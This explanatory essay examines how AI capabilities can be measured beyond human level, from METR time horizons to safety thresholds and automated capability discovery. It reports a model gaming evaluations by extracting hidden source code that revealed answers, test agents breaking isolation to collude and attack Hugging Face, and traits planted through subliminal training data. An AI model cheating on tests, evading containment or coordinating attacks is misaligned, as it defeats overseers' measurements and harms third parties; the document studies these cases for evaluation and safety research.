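A test can also show that a machine is ahead of humans without meaningfully measuring the size of its lead. One program reached the maximum Pac-Man score of 999,990 points, nearly four times the best human score of 266,330. Hernández-Orallo calls this ratio meaningless because the game's designers chose the points arbitrarily.

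### How human working time becomes a score

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which uses human working time as its unit. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, researchers keep replacing tests that machines have mastered, and scores on the new test can't be compared with those on the old one. Human time puts tasks of a few seconds and eight hours on the same scale.

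METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of human time. One way to write the curve is

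p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a human needs for the task, and *b* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

Actual results are less smooth than the curve. METR at one point estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

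METR's time horizon can rise far above an hour or a day, because people can work on a single problem for months. A model gets the same credit for an eight-hour task whether it finishes in ten minutes or takes all day. A tester can't lengthen a task by adding more of the same work, since METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks.

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus objects to measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. One of his examples is a payment-processing program that took experts an average of 23 hours 37 minutes to write. A task can take a day because it needs a difficult idea or because it has many simple parts, and one kind might be much easier for a machine than the other. The time also depends on who does the work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticises METR's human sample as small and biased, and METR itself says its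 times are closer to those of a new employee than to those of someone who knows the project.

The horizon is measured in human time, but it also depends on which tasks METR chooses. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and revised some of the old ones. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, to 214 minutes, while that of an early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Most of the new estimates lay within the old margins of error, but the estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

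### Where the time horizon becomes unreliable

The curve can locate a model's horizon only if the model fails often enough. Suppose that *b* is 1 and the longest tasks take 16 hours. A model with a horizon of 160 hours should succeed on about 91% of them, and one with a horizon of 1,600 hours on about 99%. If there are only five such tasks, the first model has a 62% chance of completing them all and the second a 95% chance, so five successes would hardly distinguish the two horizons.

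By May 2026, METR had estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, at 16 hours or more, but only five of its 228 tasks took people that long. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its estimates were already imprecise before then. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks.

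The unit was also becoming less reliable. The collection included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. Timing people on long tasks is expensive. METR elsewhere assumes a rate of $150 an hour for skilled work, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. At that rate, four attempts at a 40-hour task would cost $24,000, and a failed attempt would provide no completion time.

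These are limits of the collection, and they lie well below the limits of human ability. The same can happen with much shorter tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test in which models must answer without first writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the tasks, so the estimated horizon ranged from eight minutes to an hour. People can easily do tasks that take longer than an hour, so adding harder ones could extend the scale.

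GPT-5.6 Sol raised a problem that longer tasks would not solve. In June 2026, METR (2026) found more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends on how METR treats such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% range |
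|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The upper end of the second range is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of these figures robust.

METR's standard practice is to count a cheating attempt as a failure, which makes sense for anyone who wants the work done as instructed. But this may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with a different ability, finding a fault in the test. Leaving the attempt out avoids both assumptions, but doing so removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Even when reviewers caught the model cheating, they had to decide what that showed about its ability.

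### The November 2026 update

METR revised its tests again in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

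The update therefore raised the ceiling on tasks. But Newsroom America describes the human times for the added tasks as estimates, so the ceiling on units may remain a problem.

Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that mechanically scored tests favour clear-cut tasks over the messier work people do in practice, and that OpenAI's internal data show much shorter horizons on that messier work. METR agrees that its older tasks are cleaner than most real work. A model can therefore have a horizon of a working week on those tasks and still perform below the human level on others.

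METR's staff could presumably recognise a useful test, so their verdict is good evidence that the models did badly. But if a model designed a test whose value the staff could not see, they would give it the same low mark. They could reduce this risk by trying the test on other models, but only if they thought it was worth trying.

METR has also proposed a measure that depends less on a pass mark. The *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which a person and a model achieve the same improvement for the same money. The model is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each further 1% of speed, and that the six models tested had expenditure horizons between $0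 and $3,300. If a model became cheaper than people at every budget, its expenditure horizon would be undefined. Models could still be compared by training time, although people would still have chosen training speed as the goal.

### Scales built from the results of machines

A scale can also do without human scores from the start. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, places models and tests on one scale by using only the models' results. It uses a method that psychologists developed for exams, in which each model has an ability *C* and each test has a difficulty *D*. In simplified form, the expected score is

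score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where *a* sets how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known results together.

Suppose that *a* is 1 for two tests, and the old test has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 88% on the old test, so its ability is about 2. It scores 50% on the new test, so that test also has a difficulty of about 2. Model B scores 88% on the new test, so its ability is about 4. B would have scored 98% on the old test, close to the maximum, but the new test shows a clear difference between the two models, and none of these estimates requires knowing how people would do on either test.

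Epoch's staff still decide which tests to include, and people wrote or selected the tasks in them. An index built mostly on mathematics and programming would mainly measure ability in those fields. The tests also still have a ceiling, because a model with perfect scores on all of them could have any ability above a certain level. The size of the unit is a convention, since doubling every *C* and *D* and halving every *a* would leave all the predictions unchanged.

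The form of the curve matters when people use the index to measure speed. METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes the finding in terms of progress on Epoch's index. "Twice as fast" assumes that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down. The equation gives this some meaning, because equal gains in *C* multiply the odds of success on a given test by the same amount. But other curves could rank the models in the same order and space them differently, which could make the acceleration look larger or smaller.

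Contests between machines offer another way to go beyond human opponents. In the Elo system, which chess players use, the difference *d* between two ratings predicts the stronger player's average result, with a draw counting as half a win:

expected result = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If program A averages 0.91 points per game against the world champion, its rating should be about 400 points higher than the champion's. If program B averages 0.91 against A, its rating should be about 800 points above the champion's, even though B has never played a human. Hernández-Orallo observes that such games need no judge because the outcome is determined automatically.

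The rating depends on who takes part. Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues point out in *Turing Tests with Turing Machines* that judging a player's ability requires suitable opponents. If every program in a contest has the same weakness, it may go unexploited, and the ratings will not reveal it. Outsiders may still find it, as ordinary players did with OpenAI Five. The game must also leave room for improvement. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, so extra intelligence would not raise either one's rating. People choose the game and its rules, and usually the opponents too.

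### Mathematical problems that nobody has solved

Tests built from open problems in mathematics do not require that people can already do the task. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) collects 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A separate program then checks that the proof concerns exactly the stated conjecture and adds no assumptions.

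Earlier tests of this kind used problems whose solution is an object that a program can check, such as a graph with a certain property. This excludes most research mathematics, which asks for proofs of general statements. Epoch also removed two problems from an earlier collection because its checking programs might have missed correct solutions. It estimates that 10–40% of the problems in that collection have no solution of the required kind. In the Erdős collection, a false conjecture is still a fair task because the model can disprove it.

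Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. Five models had one attempt at each problem, with $300 and 72 hours of working time. Astra solved two of the 68 and the others solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, at a total cost of over $220,000, Astra solved five. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 had been solved by 29 October, with or without AI, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI that month.

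The test can therefore record achievements that no person had managed before, although people may have been capable of them. Bloom says that mathematicians had forgotten many of the Erdős problems that AI solved earlier, and that some needed only small changes to well-known techniques. He chose these 68 problems partly to avoid such cases, and most have received a great deal of attention over several decades. Solving one of those is much better evidence of exceptional ability.

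The score is a count that doesn't use human times as a unit, but people still chose what to count. Bloom selected the problems from 652 open ones and calls his choice "a very personal and subjective judgement". Seven concern Sidon sets, sets of numbers in which different pairs have different sums, so this topic has about 10% of the weight. The collection also includes three conjectures about the minimum number of colours needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and there is a separate conjecture for each. A proof that the answer is 6 would disprove the other two conjectures and could earn three of the 68 points.

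With computer checking, no one has to follow the whole proof, but the model has more work to do. OpenAI's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the paper could cite. A model could find a correct argument and still score zero because it could not finish the translation within the budget. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) notes about an earlier set of Lean proofs.

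### Checking answers against one another

Many questions have no answer that anyone can prove or look up. For these, *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed asking a model several related questions and checking whether its answers are consistent. A tester who doesn't know how likely an event is can still check that the model's probabilities of it happening and not happening add up to 1.

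Researchers found inconsistencies in three areas. A strong chess program gave opposing evaluations to equivalent positions. GPT-4 made forecasts in which sports records got worse over time, although a record can only stay the same or improve. An AI system acting as a judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record. The method does not depend on these models, which are now old.

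An inconsistency shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one, and answers can be consistent even when all of them are wrong. For example, a forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance passes the check on opposite outcomes without knowing anything about the events. Consistency checks are therefore better at finding faults in a superhuman system than at measuring how good it is.

People also have to choose the relations that the answers must satisfy. Some of these follow from logic or from the rules of a game, but the bail example depends on the moral view that a worse criminal record should not help a defendant. Most people would accept this, but a consistency check on a disputed moral question could penalise a model for rejecting the tester's opinion.

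### Replacing human judges

Hernández-Orallo argued in 2020 that machines should replace humans both as the models to imitate and as the judges. He distinguishes the effort needed to produce a test problem, to solve it and to verify the solution. A difficult maze is hard to design, but anyone can see whether a robot has got out. A route planner's answer is hard to verify, because showing that no other route is better requires considering many alternatives. As machines improve, people will find it harder to invent problems that challenge the machines and to verify the results. Training can make people better judges, but he expects them to stop improving at a level that machines can surpass.

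Hernández-Orallo's proposal for *adversarial testing* is inspired by a method of training image generators. In that method, one network produces images while another tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. Adversarial testing also uses competition, but instead of imitating anything, a machine looks for the problems that reveal most about the system being tested. As in the anytime test he designed with Dowe, the problems match the system's level, so the system usually has about an even chance of solving each one. The tester could keep learning as the systems improved.

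The main objection is that someone must still decide what counts as success. The network that judges images can learn because each training image is labelled as real or not. Without real examples, the tester needs another standard, and Hernández-Orallo accepts that it must have a measure of progress. A program can record whether an agent survived 1,000 steps in a simulated world, but someone had to choose survival as the goal. He finds it hard to see how humans could stop being the reference for translation, because a good translation should affect its readers as the original affects its own readers.

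His evidence that machines can be better judges has the same feature. He cites research in which programs judged the personalities of social media users more accurately than people did. In the best-known of these studies, accuracy was measured against the users' own answers to a questionnaire.

The objection does not show that people have to do the marking themselves. In the Erdős collection, people decide which statements matter and a program checks proofs that may be too long for anyone to read. This works because the program follows fixed rules that people understand. A judge trained on examples is harder to trust, since people can test it directly only on answers they can mark. In METR's November tests, models were still worse than people at marking philosophical arguments.

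## Whether dangerous capabilities lie outside the tasks humans do

When a measure of intelligence misses an ability, a machine gets less credit than it deserves. When a safety test misses one, a company may release a machine that can do serious harm. The anthropocentrism objection therefore also has a version about safety:

1. Safety tests cover a sample of tasks, mostly ones that human experts do.
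2. A machine can be weak at the sampled tasks and strong at others.
3. Some of those other abilities could cause serious harm.
4. Therefore a low score on the tests does not show that the machine is harmless.

The argument concerns *off-distribution capabilities*, abilities at tasks that humans neither perform nor normally think to test. Its first premise is roughly true, and its second is true at least sometimes, since small language models that write badly still predict text better than people do.

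The objection depends mainly on its third premise. If that premise means only that a machine could have dangerous abilities outside the sampled tasks, it is true but proves little, because no finite set of tests can prove that anything is harmless. It gives us a reason to distrust a low score only if a machine that does badly on the sampled tasks is reasonably likely to have dangerous abilities outside them.

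Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous, and the tests never flag a safe model and catch nine in ten of the models whose dangerous ability is on the list. If every dangerous ability is on the list, a model that passes has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models have only abilities that are off the list and don't affect the scores, the chance is about 6%. If nearly all of them do, the chance stays close to 10%, and the tests were hardly worth running. People who disagree about the argument mostly disagree about what share of dangerous models have only these undetected abilities, which nobody has measured.

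### Safety thresholds in human terms

Developers of advanced models promise to take extra precautions when a model reaches certain levels of ability, called thresholds. Many of these thresholds refer to people. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use known kinds of weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists from whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop new kinds. Anthropic treated Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

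The company also judged that Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy behind these thresholds mentions an earlier benchmark of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and an earlier threshold at which a model could fully automate entry-level AI research.

Referring to people makes sense when the danger is misuse, because how much harm a model adds depends on what its user could already do. A safety test therefore has to specify who the user is. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic judged that its model Sonnet 5 gave limited help to people who otherwise could not develop such weapons, but was uncertain how much it might speed up those who already had expertise. The assessment would be less useful without this reference to what people can do.

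Taken literally, the CB-2 threshold covers only work that some specialist could do. A model that designed a weapon no specialist could have designed would fall outside that wording, but it would be unreasonable to read the threshold as exempting such a model.

Some thresholds do not compare AI with a human expert. One Anthropic threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can pursue goals on their own and conceal what they are doing. Another is met if AI has compressed two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that this means progress in AI systems' abilities, not researchers' productivity.

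OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities that create new risks of severe harm. In an accompanying announcement, OpenAI said that a "High" capability could amplify existing pathways to such harm, while a "Critical" one could introduce "unprecedented new pathways". The "Critical" level explicitly allows for dangers that no human has ever posed.

Evidence of an unprecedented pathway is harder to define. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra. It based this on its own evaluations and on expert assessments, both of which depend on people having some idea of what to look for. Eleven days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework. Anthropic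 had admitted a similar difficulty in February, when it wrote that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

So the first premise needs a qualification. The thresholds increasingly describe outcomes, but developers still have to use tasks that somebody chose to judge whether a model has reached them. People can't do some of those tasks unaided. For example, Anthropic's automated tests for CB-2 include modelling RNA sequences and predicting how well a virus's protein shell will package its contents, which scientists do with software and laboratory experiments.

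### A preference hidden in numbers

One piece of evidence for the worry is *subliminal learning*. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that one language model passed on a trait to another through data that look meaningless to people. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment and examined why it works.

The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then train a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but when the researchers ask for its favourite animal, it says "cat" much more often than before.

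A model can pass on a fondness for cats to another model through training data made up of three-digit numbers. Nobody would put this on a list of expert tasks, and a person who inspected the data would find nothing wrong with it. A more harmful trait might spread the same way, so the effect is an example of a potentially dangerous machine property that human intuition would not have led anyone to test.

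But the effect depends heavily on how the researchers train the student. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the model's original weights alone and adds a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here *W₀* is the grid of original weights, *A* and *B* are much narrower grids that training adjusts, and *α* controls the strength of the correction. The *rank* *r* is the width of the narrow grids. If *W₀* has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it contains nine million numbers, while a correction of rank 8 needs only 48,000.

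Nief and colleagues found that the trait spread best at intermediate LoRA ranks. A preference for cats spread best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not spread at all. The effect disappeared when they adjusted all the weights instead of using LoRA.

The text around the question also mattered. One student model was trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. When the conversation opened with the same standard instruction as the training examples, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers, compared with 9% before training. Without that instruction, it mentioned them in 13%.

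Nief and colleagues reasonably conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile and unstable way to transmit behaviour, but the effect can be strong. When the opening instruction identified the student as ChatGPT in both training and testing, wolves appeared in up to 98% of its answers. Their experiments used small models whose weights are public, but Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI does not disclose how it trains models for customers, so nobody outside the company can check whether the same explanation holds for those models.

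The result is also limited as evidence about dangerous capabilities. The teacher was not using a skill, since the preference leaked into its numbers as a side effect. The researchers knew to test for the leak by asking about animals because they had planted the preference themselves. The experiment shows that models can have unsuspected properties, but it doesn't estimate how many of those properties are dangerous.

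### One agent's score and the work of hundreds

A safety test usually scores one model working alone and compares it with what one expert could do. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

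METR found that the agents reached milestones that none of them could have reached alone. This was often because some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments that would give the others useful information. An agent that does this lowers its own score while making the group more capable. The average of the individual scores would then underestimate what the agents could do together, and might even fall as the group's ability rose.

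METR's counts are approximate because its three investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and because the data missed a small part of the activity. But the conclusion about measurement would be the same if there had been 400 agents instead of 700.

This is not a clear case of an off-distribution capability, because people also break into computers, share what they find and divide up work, and a company can easily employ 700 of them. The incident shows that testers used the wrong unit. A large team would be a fairer human comparison than the single professionals METR usually uses, although timing a team would cost far more. Testers can also run several agents together. Anthropic's July document includes such tests, but lists them under general capabilities rather than evaluations of catastrophic risk.

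### Dangers at tasks people already do

The best-documented dangerous abilities are at tasks humans already do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to attack from start to finish. Human attackers and professional security testers do this kind of work. According to R&D World, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. In later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

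Each model made only ten attempts, so a difference between 3 and 6 successes could easily be due to chance and is weak evidence of which model is better. But the test, which was built entirely from human expertise, still produced strong evidence of danger, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

Persuasion is another human task. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text message with a human or an AI system, and rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The debaters shifted opinions 8.3 points more than a conversation on a neutral subject did, and the AI systems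 shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Forty-three of the debaters then practised for eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. In a separate experiment with real donations to Save the Children, AI raised more than three times as much as professional canvassers.

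A debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and came almost immediately. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the length and speed of human messages, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

This last result gives the worry some support. A tester who wanted a fair contest might well have imposed those limits from the start and found a tie, but nobody using AI to sway an election would slow it to human speed. Matching the test conditions to people can therefore hide a danger, even at a task that people do. Still, the researchers found the advantage by testing the AI without the limits, and did not have to invent a task that people do not do.

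Persuasion also shows that a safety policy can leave out a danger for ordinary reasons, not because the danger is foreign to human experience. OpenAI decided in April 2025 to handle persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework, through rules for its models and products. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says that it is not meant to be comprehensive and concentrates on the catastrophic risks the company prioritises most. Anthropic tests separately for influence campaigns, and found that a version of Opus 5 without safeguards was well below the level needed to run one on its own.

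People mostly find dangerous capabilities in tasks humans do because those are the tasks they test, so the documented cases are a biased sample, as are the known cases of unfamiliar competence. Actual harm is somewhat better evidence, because victims may notice it whether or not anyone had tested for it. The attack on Hugging Face was unexpected in its scale, but it was still a computer break-in, which humans also carry out. Harm that no victim can trace to a machine would be missing from this evidence too.

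Dangerous abilities seem to grow along with ordinary ones, which is a stronger reason to doubt the third premise. Anthropic gave Opus 5 no special training for cyber tasks and attributes its skill at them to general improvement. If this is typical, a model that is dangerous in some unfamiliar way will usually also do well at familiar work, so testers will have a reason to examine it more closely.

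General ability is only loosely connected to dangerous capabilities, however, so testers can use it to decide which models to worry about but not to determine exactly what each one can do. Opus 5 was comparable to Anthropic's Mythos 5 at AI research but substantially behind it at exploiting software flaws. On the automated chemical and biological tests, Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly beat it, yet Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger in that area.

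### Harm makes a result human-relevant

The worry conflates two ideas: that a dangerous ability might lie outside the tasks humans *do*, and that it might lie outside the outcomes humans *care about*. The second is impossible if the danger is serious harm to people, because anything that could injure or impoverish people matters to them, even if no human has ever done it.

For example, no radiologist tries to read a patient's race from an X-ray, but people care a great deal if a machine does so and then gives some patients worse diagnoses. A tester can measure this disparity by comparing errors across groups of patients, without knowing how the machine works or needing a human performance for comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment has the same advantage. It measured the amount of money donated, so an AI's success counted in full even if it used a method no canvasser would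 use.

This distinction removes the case for solving the problem with a non-human weighting. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence gives almost no weight to environments as complex as a corporate network or a biological laboratory. A machine could become extremely dangerous in those environments while its score barely changed, so the measure would be worse for tracking dangerous capabilities than a list drawn up by security experts.

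The remaining worry concerns the routes to a harmful outcome. Researchers can let a machine ask for donations and see what happens, but they cannot let it attempt a catastrophe, so they have to test intermediate steps on the routes they know. They could therefore wrongly judge a machine safe when it can cause the catastrophe by another route, just as a lock-picking test would wrongly clear a burglar who can't pick locks but can climb in through the roof.

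Many unfamiliar routes would still include familiar steps. A burglar who enters through the roof still has to carry the television out, and a new kind of weapon would still have to be made, checked and delivered. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold includes all three of those steps. Testers can reduce the risk of missing an unfamiliar route by concentrating on steps that nearly every route needs. The risk is greatest where the whole route runs through software, because a machine could then complete it without anyone making or carrying anything. Researchers can also simulate these routes most fully, and can score the final result while letting the machine choose how to reach it.

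### Survival as evidence

Another argument starts from the same facts and reaches a more reassuring conclusion. It dates from 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4:

1. On a neutral measure, one that does not favour the tasks people care about, language models may already be far more intelligent than humans.
2. If intelligence in that sense became dangerous at around the human level, we should have expected a catastrophe by now.
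3. We are still alive.
4. Therefore we should think it less likely that intelligence in that sense is dangerous at that level.

The form of the argument is sound. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that passing the human level is dangerous and that, if it is, there was an 80% chance of a catastrophe by now. If no catastrophe has happened, she should lower her 50% estimate to about 17%.

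The first premise is much weaker. Its evidence is that even GPT-2 beat people at predicting text, but that is one task, and a measure based entirely on it is no more neutral than one based entirely on chess. One reply to the argument was that if GPT-4 were so brilliant, we would have heard of it doing things people recognised as genius. The answer was that people might not recognise genius in areas they neither understand nor care about. This is possible, but it also means that nobody has evidence of such genius.

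Even if we grant the first premise, the argument only counts against people who expected a system to start planning, or reflecting on its own values, just because its overall intelligence had passed some level. Someone who thinks the danger comes from particular abilities, such as breaking into computers and carrying out long plans, would have expected GPT-2 to be harmless, so our survival up to 2023 gives them no reason to change their mind.

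Using survival as evidence is also a problem, because if everyone had died, nobody would be left to notice. Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. The problem matters less for smaller disasters, which would have left witnesses.

The argument still supports a useful but narrower conclusion. If models far better than people at predicting text were harmless for years, skill at prediction alone is a poor sign of danger. This matters for a recent OpenAI proposal that developers agree on limits to how far future systems may exceed human abilities. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, the limits would rise as safety improved and people became more capable. *Perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text, is one suggested way to set them, alongside other tests.

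A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, and lower is better. Measuring perplexity requires no human experts, task list or marking, so developers could use it to compare progress. But they would need the other tests as well to determine when a system has become dangerously more capable than we are.

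### Searching for abilities nobody listed

If the risk lies in abilities nobody thought to test, one response is to let a machine propose the tests. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) designed a method for finding what they call "unknown unknowns". One language model acts as a scientist and invents tasks for a subject model, which may be a copy of itself.

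The scientist starts from an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting. In each round it sees a random selection from the archive, proposes a new family of tasks and writes a program to present and score them. It then compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards any that is not "interestingly new". The subject attempts the tasks that remain. The archive records the tasks the subject consistently solves as capabilities and those it consistently fails as failures.

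With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at a cost of about ten cents each. Surprisingly, GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to make three simple changes to a sentence in order. About a fifth of the proposals still counted as new at the end, which suggests that there were more tasks to find.

Repeated searches with GPT-4o as the scientist produced similar collections of tasks, but this may only show that the same model tends to propose the same kinds of task. When Lu and colleagues made Claude Sonnet 3.5 the scientist and kept GPT-4o as the subject, they got 2,873 tasks, many of kinds that GPT-4o had not proposed. They recommend using several scientists, though different models may still miss the same kinds of task because all of them learned mostly from human writing.

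Human judgement enters the method at several points. The scientist decides what is interesting, and a model trained on human text presumably finds roughly the same things interesting as people do. The tasks fell into groups such as puzzles, programming, creative writing and law. One of the most exotic was to invent a language for creatures that navigate by echo in a dark ocean, but a science-fiction writer would recognise even that assignment.

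The researchers also used people to check the results. Survey participants judged 92.2% of GPT-4o's tasks to be clear and valid. This is a reasonable check on quality, but a task that tested a real ability would have counted against the method if it made no sense to people. Participants also judged whether the answers were right, and their verdicts largely agreed with the automatic scores (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 would be complete agreement). Agreement was lower on tasks that people found very difficult, where an ability beyond human experience would be most likely to appear.

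The method is better suited to finding unlisted abilities that people can recognise once they see them. This is still valuable for safety, because a developer can act on an unexpected harmful ability as soon as someone understands it. The experiments covered only written tasks with a single reply, so they could not have revealed what hundreds of agents might do together over several days. Lu and colleagues recommend using the method alongside existing safety tests, not in place of them.
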